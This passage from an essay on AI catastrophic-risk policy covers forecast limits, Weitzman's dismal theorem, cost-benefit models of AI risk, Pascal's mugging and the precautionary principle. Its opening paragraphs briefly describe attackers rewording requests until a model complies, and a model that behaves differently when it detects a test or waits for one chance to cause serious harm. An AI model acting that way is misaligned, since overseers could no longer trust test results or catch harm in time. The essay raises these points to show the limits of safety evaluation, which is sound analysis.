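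Adversaries choose their queries rather than drawing them at random. Someone who finds the query from the earlier example that succeeds 2% of the time can send it 150 times and have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. They can also reword a failed request until it works. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't learn from their failures.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Its measured probability of misbehaving could be close to zero on every query, and the extrapolation would then predict that a deployment of any size is safe. Scenarios have a similar weakness. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might choose the harmful actions that people haven't imagined or prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, though this would make it harder for experts to share and check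 them. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from real use, which would help if people's use of the model changed gradually. It would help little with a model that waits for one opportunity to cause serious harm, because there might be no smaller failures to extrapolate from.

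## Weighing costs and benefits when the tail is fat

A government that accepts a probability of catastrophe, however uncertain, still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results with and without a measure, and recommend the measure if the improvement is worth more than it costs. A measure that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth adopting if it cost less than $100 billion.

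Money is a poor measure of very large losses, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists therefore average utility across possible outcomes, where utility measures how well off people are at each level of consumption, C. A common choice is U = −1/C. If C is 1 today, halving it lowers utility by 1, while doubling it raises utility by only 0.5. As C approaches zero, utility falls without limit, reaching −1,000 at a thousandth of today's consumption and −1 million at a millionth. The average stays finite if such outcomes are rare enough. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes conditions under which they aren't, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

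### The dismal theorem

Weitzman considers how much consumption will have grown about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. He measures growth as the natural logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. If growth follows a bell curve whose average and standard deviation we know, deep falls in consumption are so unlikely that expected utility is finite.

But people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited evidence, and the estimate may be too low. A careful forecaster averages over all the bell curves that could have produced the evidence, including some very wide ones. The result is a Student's t curve, whose tails follow a power law. With ten observations, the chance of an outcome five estimated standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3,700. If the standard deviation were known to equal the estimate, the chance would be 1 in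 3.5 million. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of them.

The last step is to compare how fast the probability shrinks with how fast the loss grows. With ten observations, doubling the fall in the logarithm of consumption makes it about 1,000 times less likely, far enough out in the tail. But it also squares the loss. If consumption falls to a millionth instead of a thousandth, utility goes from −1,000 to −1 million. The next doubling takes utility to −1 trillion, a millionfold increase in the loss, while the probability shrinks only by another factor of 1,000. The loss eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it consumes to make the risk slightly smaller.

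### The floor on consumption

Nobody can live on a millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman stops the fall at a floor, below which people die. A simpler version shows how much depends on it. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and leaves a fraction f of consumption. With utility −1/C, society would give up a share w of its consumption to remove the risk entirely, where

1/(1 − w) = (1 − p) + p/f.

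| Share of consumption left | 0.01% chance | 0.1% chance | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.09% | 0.9% | 15% |
| A hundredth | 1% | 9% | 66% |
| A thousandth | 9% | 50% | 95% |

At a 0.1% chance, the answer ranges from less than 1% of consumption to half of it. For small risks, lowering the floor tenfold has about the same effect as making the catastrophe ten times more likely. Forecasters have spent years estimating the probability, but it is hard to say what evidence would bear on the floor. A thousandth of average world consumption is around $10 a year, which nobody could survive on, so the floor in effect represents how bad it is to die.

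Weitzman connects the floor on consumption to what people pay to avoid small risks of death. He values a life at about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, so someone would pay 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. With this utility function, that implies a floor of about a hundredth of current consumption. For the end of civilisation, Weitzman tries a multiple of 1,000 instead, and finds that society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk. With a multiple of 100, the same formula gives 33%. Studies of the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs can support the multiple of 100, but they don't measure how much worse it is for everyone to die at once.

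### How fat the tail has to be

Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. Utility must also fall without limit as consumption C approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the shrinking probability. Suppose 1/C has a power-law tail with exponent α. With utility −1/C, the loss is proportional to 1/C, so the expected loss is infinite only if α is 1 or below. More generally, it is infinite only if α is no greater than η − 1, where η is a standard measure of risk aversion that equals 2 for this utility function.

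Nordhaus then estimated α from changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of country-years. The estimate was about 4.2 for all disasters in the sample and 2.4 for the very largest. If α is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

This is good evidence that ordinary economic disasters don't produce an infinite expected loss, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. The data at the far end of the tail come entirely from Liberia. The countries that collapsed also had neighbours and trading partners that hadn't collapsed and could send help, whereas a global catastrophe would leave nobody outside to do so.

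Nordhaus also suggests testing a cost-benefit study by including rarer and rarer events and checking whether its recommendation levels off. For example, a planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow building can calculate the distance for a once-in-100-years earthquake, then for a once-in-1,000-years one, and so on. The planner can use the recommended distance if it levels off, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance. The table above fails this test because the recommended sacrifice keeps rising towards 100% as the floor falls.

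### Why a thin tail can justify as much action

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two forecasts of global warming, one with a thin tail and one with a power-law tail with an α of 4/3. Both give a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. In this simple model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and a policy is worth more when an extra unit of consumption is more valuable. Pindyck argues that this value can be very large but not infinite, and therefore holds it constant above some temperature.

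If the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once warming reaches 6°C, when a seventh of consumption is left, that unit is worth on average about 11 times as much as today under the thin-tailed forecast and only 9 times as much under the fat-tailed one. If the value stops rising at 15°C instead, the unit is worth 13 times as much under the thin-tailed forecast and 17 times as much under the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed forecast can justify more action because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming. It puts the chance of at least 2°C at 36%, compared with 23% under the fat-tailed forecast.

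The result depends on caring about moderate outcomes as well as extreme ones. Someone who wants AI policy to prevent fraud, accidents and job losses could find a strong case for it even without a fat tail. But the tail matters a great deal for someone concerned only with extinction, as Pindyck accepts.

Pindyck also points out that the money to avoid different catastrophes comes from the same budget. If society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each of twelve catastrophes considered alone, avoiding all of them would take 120% of its income. It must therefore be willing to pay less for each when it considers them together. A calculation that treats AI as the only danger will usually recommend spending too much on preventing an AI catastrophe, because preventing pandemics and nuclear war also takes money.

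### Whose welfare, and how many people

Some critics make a narrower objection. They point out that the theorem shows only that one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption has infinite value, not that society should save everything. Someone dying of thirst may value the first sip of water above all else without needing a lake. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that nobody can guarantee consumption in a future that may include a catastrophe. If precautions only make the worst outcomes rarer, the expected loss can still be infinite however much effort society puts into them.

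Millner thinks the objection to the utility function is much stronger. A utility function can instead level off at a finite minimum, with a parameter setting how low that minimum is. In Millner's example, raising this parameter from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of extra future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further makes little difference. A finite minimum removes the infinity, but somebody still has to choose the parameter, and that choice is partly ethical. Surveys may not settle it either, because Millner shows that total welfare can fall without limit when a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk, even if every individual's utility has a minimum.

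The usual calculation also averages utility over the people who are alive, so it would register no loss if half of humanity died and the survivors were as well off as before. Adding up utility instead would register a loss of half. Millner prefers a third rule, which counts only the amount by which each person's utility exceeds a fixed level. If everyone has a utility of 6 and the level is 2, the death of half the population counts as a loss of 2 units per original person, compared with 3 under simple addition. The choice of rule is especially important for AI because a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people without making the survivors much poorer.

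### Weitzman's own reading

Weitzman never recommended spending all of the world's income on climate policy. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the infinity "a side show". Economists can easily remove it with a floor, a cap or a cut-off, but their advice then depends on which one they used and where they set it. Weitzman thinks they should publish results under many assumptions and express less confidence in all of those results.

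Weitzman still thinks the uncertainty favours stronger action. A policymaker who considers a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally plausible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because failing to prepare for a disaster does more harm than preparing for one that never happens. People buy fire insurance for the same reason. Pindyck's example shows that the fat-tailed model doesn't always justify more action, so a policymaker should check that it does before relying on this argument.

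The modest reading holds up against the criticism much better than the literal one. Weitzman listed "runaway rogue computers" among other possible global catastrophes, though he considered climate change especially worrying. Nordhaus also mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a reason to keep paying attention to the tails.

### How much risk to accept for growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of analysis to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good, which ends the risk but keeps the gains.

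In Jones's model, one more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts today's ratio at about six. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday adds less and less to their lives, while death would still take away everything they value.

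How quickly it rises depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society uses AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With −1/C, plus a constant that makes life worth living, society stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. The same formula can be used for other levels of risk:

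| Extinction risk per year | Logarithmic utility | Utility based on −1/C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% total risk | 27 years, 2.6% total risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% total risk |
| 2% | Never start | Never start |

Under logarithmic utility, society accepts a *higher* total risk when the technology is safer, because it goes on using AI for much longer. The deliberately simple model assumes that the annual risk is known and constant and that society can switch AI off. In reality, the danger might come in one short period or remain after people try to stop. The table is therefore a poor guide to when to stop using AI, but it shows how much results can differ between two reasonable-looking utility functions with the same forecast.

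Jones's 2025 paper *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even when the welfare of future generations was given no weight.

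The expert panel's 2% forecast gives a similar range. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in one by 2050 is between 0.2% and 2%. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $20,000 to $200,000 per American, or roughly 1% to 10% of GDP a year until 2050. If the available measures could remove only a tenth of the risk, they would be worth a tenth as much. Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and the case for a particular budget depends on that as much as on the forecast.

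The dismal theorem doesn't apply to either calculation, because death counts as a finite loss in both. Some people reject this treatment of extinction and think a permanent loss calls for a different kind of rule.

### When the benefits are fat-tailed too

AI's benefits could also be extreme. Whether they balance an extreme downside depends on what is being counted.

If it is consumption, the utility functions above greatly reduce the value of the upper tail, because the same curvature that makes extreme poverty terrible makes extreme wealth only slightly better than ordinary wealth. Someone who had to live on the winnings from the coin game in the first section would value the game at only $4 with logarithmic utility, and at $3 with −1/C, even though the average winnings are infinite.

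This effect is strong in Jones's model. When utility is based on −1/C, where C is consumption, life today has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Society should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction for a single chance at infinite wealth, even if there would be no growth without AI. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, it should accept any risk short of certainty.

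Lives are different, because cost-benefit analysts normally treat saving ten million people as ten times as good as saving one million. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths for 25 years, it would save 150 million lives, close to the 160 million expected deaths from a 2% chance of extinction. Longer lives can also justify more risk than greater wealth. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. Halving their death rate would raise the value of their remaining lives by a third, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even with no increase in consumption.

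Two things can change this comparison. First, the benefit counts only if people can't get it more safely. If slower development would bring the same cures two years later, rushing would save 12 million lives rather than 150 million. Second, extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI doubles everyone's lifespan and a 2% chance that it kills everyone. For people alive today, the expected gain is five times the expected loss. But if future generations matter 100 times as much as the present one, and could get the longer lives later by a safer route, the expected loss is about 20 times the gain.

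Cost-benefit analysis can fail when both the benefits and the losses are unlimited, because an infinite expected gain minus an infinite expected loss has no defined value and can't be used to decide whether to go ahead. Anyone who uses unlimited losses to argue for stopping AI therefore needs a reason to treat the benefits as limited. Diminishing utility is a good reason if the benefit is wealth, but a weak one for lives.

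### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Critics say warnings about AI work in the same way, by using an enormous loss to make a tiny probability seem important. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a modern version of Pascal's argument in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward the next day. Whenever Pascal says the promise is too unlikely, the mugger offers a bigger reward, until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

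Nordhaus has a similar objection to the dismal theorem. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. If utility can fall without limit, we should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. This is a convincing reason to reject the assumption that utility can fall without limit. Whether it is also a reason to ignore AI risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost to prevent.

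A 2% chance isn't tiny. An American's chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 in 8,000 a year, and people wear seat belts to reduce that risk without considering it a Pascal's wager. The number of people alive also limits the stakes, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths, which wouldn't justify a large sacrifice. The wager becomes a problem mainly when someone combines a very small probability with trillions of possible future lives. This reply won't persuade people who think the 2% is baseless, but they object to the forecast rather than to multiplying probabilities by stakes.

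When the probability really is tiny, one solution is to put a limit on utility. Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky showing that, if utility is bounded, changing what happens in sufficiently improbable events never reverses a preference between two options. The mugger can then keep raising the offer without ever getting the wallet. But close to the limit, saving another billion people would add almost nothing to utility, which is hard to accept.

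Another solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below one depends on how the risk is divided up. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day falls at the threshold, but over a century it adds up to 3.6%. A government that dismissed each day's risk separately would ignore a total risk larger than the experts' estimate for AI.

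It may be better to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. If a promise of ten times the reward is less than a tenth as believable, raising the offer lowers its expected value. This amounts to giving such promises a tail with α above 1. People can also ask whether the opposite outcome is just as likely, since the mugger might punish those who pay and reward those who refuse. Without evidence favouring either outcome, the two cancel out. The same question applies to AI, because someone can always imagine that a safety rule would cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one. A supporter of the rule therefore needs evidence that it is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, and imagining a larger catastrophe doesn't provide that evidence.

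## When the possible loss is permanent: the case for precaution

Cost-benefit analysis treats extinction as a very large loss, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that this is a mistake for a small class of dangers. In their view, if an action might ruin all of humanity or the living world, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, however attractive the benefits.

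### From ruin to the burden of proof

The argument starts from the fact that some losses are permanent. A gambler who loses everything can earn more money and play again, but an extinct species can't come back. Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by adding up the damage for as long as it lasts, so they count a harm that lasts forever as infinite. They consider killing everyone far more than ten times as bad as killing a tenth of humanity, because it also destroys humanity's future.

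Most of the AI catastrophes in the forecasts would not be ruin in this sense. Both XPT groups put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at about a fifth or a quarter of the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The rule therefore directly covers only that share of the risk, plus any catastrophe from which survivors could never recover.

The second premise is that small risks of ruin add up. If a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin looks reasonable once, it will look reasonable the next time, and anyone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined.

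People usually learn from disasters and prepare better for the next one, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Having survived so far is also weak evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe. Taleb and colleagues would instead look at how the system is connected, because they think scientists can often tell whether a harm could spread everywhere without being able to say how likely it is.

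Finally, they argue that doubt about a forecast should raise our estimate of the chance of ruin. Suppose the best estimate puts the food supply five units above the level at which society collapses, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of collapse is about 1 in 3.5 million if the standard deviation is one unit, and about 1 in 160 if it is two. Someone who distrusts the forecast should therefore be more careful. Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, uses the same reasoning against people who say we should wait because climate models are unreliable. But the reasoning works only when the best estimate is on the safe side. When the forecast chance of ruin is already very high, as Yampolskiy's is, doubt lowers it.

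From these premises, Taleb and colleagues derive the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. Some campaigners want the same rule for AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which according to PauseAI has more than 110,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake.

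The burden of proof is heavy. To keep the total risk of ruin below 1% over 10,000 exposures, each exposure must carry a risk of less than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 3 million trials without ruin. A developer could meet this standard only with a theoretical argument, for example that any harm would stay local.

### Which way the risk is going

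The ruin arithmetic is correct for a constant risk. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 63% for a 1-in-10,000 risk taken 10,000 times. But a risk that shrinks fast enough never adds up to much:

| Risk of ruin at each step | Total after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
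| Starts at 1% and halves each time | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the step | 2.9% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| Starts at 0.01% and doubles each time | 10% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the total risk eventually reaches 100% in theory, but it would still be below 50% after a trillion trillion steps, so "eventually certain" can mean very little. With doubling, the total passes 60% at the thirteenth step. Taleb and colleagues say that we must treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it, but this follows only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't fall quickly.

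AI could follow any of these patterns. The risk would fall if developers learned from small failures faster than new models created new dangers, as happened with airliners. It would rise if each generation of models could do more damage than the last and the lessons from older models didn't carry over. The risk could also be a single exposure, if most of the danger comes from the first system that people can't control.

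Most of these forecasts imply that the yearly risk will rise over the next few decades. In the AI models' answers, the risk is highest in the 2030s and 2040s. Both XPT groups' answers also imply a higher yearly risk after 2030 than before it, while those of LEAP's experts imply a roughly constant one. In all these forecasts the yearly risk falls by about half at most after 2050, far less than the halving at every step that would cap the total risk. At 0.07% a year, a catastrophe would become more likely than not after about a thousand years, but nobody can sensibly forecast AI policy that far ahead. The ruin arithmetic is therefore a good reason not to judge each new model in isolation, but it gives little reason to treat disaster as inevitable.

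### Why crops but not reactors

Taleb and colleagues intend the rule only for the few cases in which harm can spread through the whole system, is irreversible, and can end in total ruin. For everything else, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Taleb and his co-authors exempt small-scale nuclear power because a reactor accident is terrible but local. They would apply the rule if the world used so much nuclear power that the harm could spread beyond the local area. Taleb disclosed that the American nuclear operators' association had paid him for lecturing in 2011. They also exempt vaccines, which they believe carry no systemic risk.

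Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops meet all the conditions. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody can separate them afterward. Farmers also plant the same few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, but a company can put a new gene into much of the food supply within a few years. When supporters say such crops could prevent famine, Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

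Plant scientists strongly disagree. Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, points out that no crop variety grows everywhere, because each must suit the local temperature, soil and day length. Adapting a plant to a new region takes far more genes than have ever been known to move between plants. Most plant diseases also occur only in particular conditions, so one disease could hardly destroy a crop worldwide. And if a dangerous plant of this kind were possible, conventional breeding could produce it too.

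Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, objects to treating GMOs as a category, because a plant without an allergen and a plant that survives drought have nothing in common that would make both dangerous. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, make a similar complaint about the international agreement on biosafety, which singles out organisms made with modern biotechnology regardless of the product's risk.

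These critics don't answer everything, since Parrott Lab concentrates on a worldwide crop failure, while Taleb and colleagues also worried about slow health effects that tests might miss. But the critics are right about the most important condition, because they give biological reasons to think that the harm would stay local. Taleb and colleagues had tried to rule out such replies in advance by arguing that an expert on risk needn't be a biologist, just as an expert on roulette odds needn't be a carpenter. That comparison fails here because whether a gene can spread around the world is a question about biology. For the same reason, applying the rule to AI requires knowing a good deal about AI.

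### Testing AI against the conditions

AI meets the condition about spreading more clearly than crops do, because a copied program works equally well anywhere, while a crop needs suitable soil. The AI worm and the shared models described earlier are evidence that harm from AI can spread, but only for damage to computers and finances. Whether the risk stays local also depends on scale, as it does for nuclear power. A scheduling tool in one hospital poses a local risk, but a single model that ran most of the world's hospitals would pose a global one.

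Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause irreversible harm. Extinction would be irreversible, and so would a permanent loss of control over AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. Yampolskiy thinks control of a superintelligence is impossible. No superintelligence exists on which to test either view. On a smaller scale, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is already irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall every copy of published weights. Modified genes in wild plants raise the same problem.

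The hardest condition to apply is that the risk of ruin must be genuine, and Taleb and colleagues never say how to tell whether it is. The XPT's figures for extinction by 2100 are 38 to 300 times the 1-in-10,000 risk in their example, but critics consider such figures baseless. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, most versions of the principle require some threshold of scientific knowledge before it applies, and AI probably doesn't meet one while experts disagree so much. Taleb and colleagues would conclude from the same disagreement that the principle does apply, since nobody can claim to be nearly certain that a superintelligent system would be safe.

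AI as people use it today therefore meets the condition about spreading, at least for disruption, but the case for possible ruin rests mostly on systems that don't exist yet. That case is a reasonable basis for demanding proof of safety from anyone who wants to build those systems, but a weak one for demanding the same proof for every chatbot.

### What Taleb and Read say about AI

Taleb doesn't apply the rule to AI. In September 2024, the podcaster Walker asked him about it in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan (#158)*. Taleb answered that a robot couldn't climb stairs and that people could always shut down a computer. "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know," he said. When Walker suggested that AI might automate AI research and improve itself, Taleb replied that if that happened, it would be time to worry and impose constraints.

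This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, in which waiting for evidence is the central mistake. The best defence is that, in the same interview, Taleb opposes releasing modified crops into nature but not studying them in a laboratory, and he would treat AI research the same way. The distinction works less well for AI, because a capable model with internet access can act on the world while researchers are still studying it.

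Taleb's examples are also out of date. Robots could already climb stairs in 2024, and AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, though under human direction. His more recent warnings about AI were about overpriced shares and bankruptcies among software companies. He gave them in a February 2026 interview covered in Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*

His co-author Rupert Read, a philosopher, is much more worried, for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In *What is to be done?*, a summary of a talk, Read doubts that people will ever build a superintelligent machine and thinks that nothing yet deserves the name "artificial intelligence". But he expects AI to make several other dangers worse, including accidental nuclear war, engineered diseases and financial collapse, and believes it could "quite easily destroy or at least massively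 diminish humanity". The two wrote the rule together and agree about ruin, but they disagree about whether the rule covers AI because they disagree about what AI is likely to do.

### When every option carries some risk

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, the rule can't distinguish small risks of ruin from large ones. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss, so a plan with a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction comes out exactly as bad as one with a 50% risk. Commenters on a blog post by Gelman (2015) added that benefits might be infinite too, and that if some risk of ruin is unavoidable, the rule leaves nothing to choose.

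Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero. They argue that scratching one's nose won't end life, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for 3 billion years. But a trillion a day for that long is about 10²⁴ variations, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10²⁴ on the chance that any one of them ends life. Multiplying even that by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so they have to round the chance down to zero, which means deciding that some probabilities are too small to matter.

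A better repair is to drop the infinity and choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, using ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. However, this requires probability estimates, which the original rule was supposed to avoid, and it would demand any sacrifice for the slightest reduction in that chance.

Precaution could even require people to build AI. Suppose other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and advanced AI would cut this to 0.01% but carries a one-off 2% risk of its own. Over a century, the total risk is 9.5% without AI and 3% with it. The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general version of this argument. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019) quotes his description of precaution as "blind pessimism", the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. Deutsch objects that existing knowledge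 isn't safe either, because a disaster may come that only new knowledge could have prevented.

The argument depends on how large the other threats are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit on natural risk at about 0.1% per century, so asteroids and volcanoes could not justify taking a 2% risk. It has to rest on human-made threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might make worse. Delay is also an option. If waiting ten years halved the risk from AI in the example, the total risk over the century would be 2.9%, almost the same as if AI were built at once. If the other threats were smaller, waiting would clearly be better.

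The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids precautions. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein calls the principle "incoherent" for this reason, and suspects that people overlook the problem because they feel losses more strongly than forgone gains and assume that natural things are safe.

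Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They too warn against adding new interventions to prevent harm, and prefer removing the source of the danger. Not building a new kind of AI leaves people with a world they have already survived. But removing something isn't always safe. Taleb told Walker about Mao's campaign to kill China's sparrows, which let insects multiply and contributed to a famine. A worldwide ban on AI would also require new interventions, including inspectors, surveillance of data centres and some way of dealing with countries that refuse. Their answer therefore supports a single company's decision not to train a model much better than it supports a global prohibition.

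### Who can raise the alarm

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers object that precaution gives a veto to anyone with a frightening enough story. Walker put a version of this objection to Taleb, saying that almost any risk can be described as systemic and that governments can't afford to plan for all of them. Taleb answered that he believes in survival and that his principle covers only certain cases.

In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues reply more fully to critics who asked whether we should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. They answer that the monster could harm only people near the lake, so the rule wouldn't apply. But this answer doesn't rule out the claim that a new telescope will provoke aliens into destroying the Earth, because that harm would be global and irreversible, and nobody can disprove the claim.

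Read's better reply, which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that any inquiry has to take some things for granted, so precaution needn't consider every threat that is merely logically possible. There must be scientific evidence that the threat is real, even if its size is unknown. That requirement is enough to dismiss the aliens, but it doesn't settle the argument about AI, because informed people disagree about whether extinction is a real possibility or only a logical one. Tetlock and his colleagues are therefore right that precaution requires a judgement of likelihood, but the judgement can be much cruder than a forecast of 2%.

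### Repaired versions of the principle

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to keep the core of the principle while meeting these objections. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. He takes three conditions for using the rule from the political philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched scenarios such as those involving aliens.

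For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a possible cure. Read's argument has the same limit, since he says detailed models are unnecessary when the upside is relatively small and the downside open-ended. Maximin also gives no guidance if both options have the same realistic worst outcome, such as extinction, whether through AI or through an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped. Gardiner's version needs no numerical probabilities, but somebody must still decide which outcomes are realistic.

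Sunstein also offers a replacement, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under its mildest form, governments should take the expected harm of unlikely catastrophes seriously, because people often ignore such risks and politicians put off measures whose benefits come later. A stronger form adds a margin, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. A government might spend up to $150 billion on a measure that prevents $100 billion of expected harm. Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein allows maximin in some cases, as long as the precaution isn't itself extremely costly or dangerous. This last form requires only a judgement that the catastrophe is plausible and that the probabilities really are unknown, while the first two require at least a rough probability.

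*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, deals most directly with the charge of incoherence. It requires precautions to be proportional, which involves two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose the version says to stop any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. If a ban on AI could also cause one through a plausible mechanism, that version can't justify the ban. Supporters of the ban could demand stronger evidence of the mechanism, but this would justify the ban only if the evidence for the danger from AI met the higher standard and the evidence for the danger from the ban did not. The second test is efficiency, which favors the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first test and protect people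 equally well.

Steel's version requires ranking dangers by how well the evidence supports them, but not estimating their probabilities. It is the most useful of the three when forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred, because people who can't agree on a probability may still agree on which of two mechanisms has more evidence. The test also distinguishes between measures that a simple appeal to precaution would treat alike. A rule that developers must report serious accidents passes easily, since it is hard to see how such reports could cause a catastrophe. A threat to bomb another country's data centres would probably fail, because the path from an air strike to a nuclear war is at least as well understood as the path from AI to extinction.

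## Whether unreliable forecasts are a reason not to restrict AI

Steel's test weighs the danger from AI against the danger from a precaution and treats the two alike. Many people who oppose restrictions would not treat them alike, because they think that anyone who wants a government to restrict something must justify the restriction, and that unreliable forecasts can't justify it.

### Why a government has to explain itself

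In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor base this argument on political legitimacy. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state isn't entitled to limit anyone's freedom because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. A government that restricts AI because of a forecast owes the public an explanation of the forecast. It has to get that explanation from the forecasters, so it can't give one if they can't show where their numbers come from.

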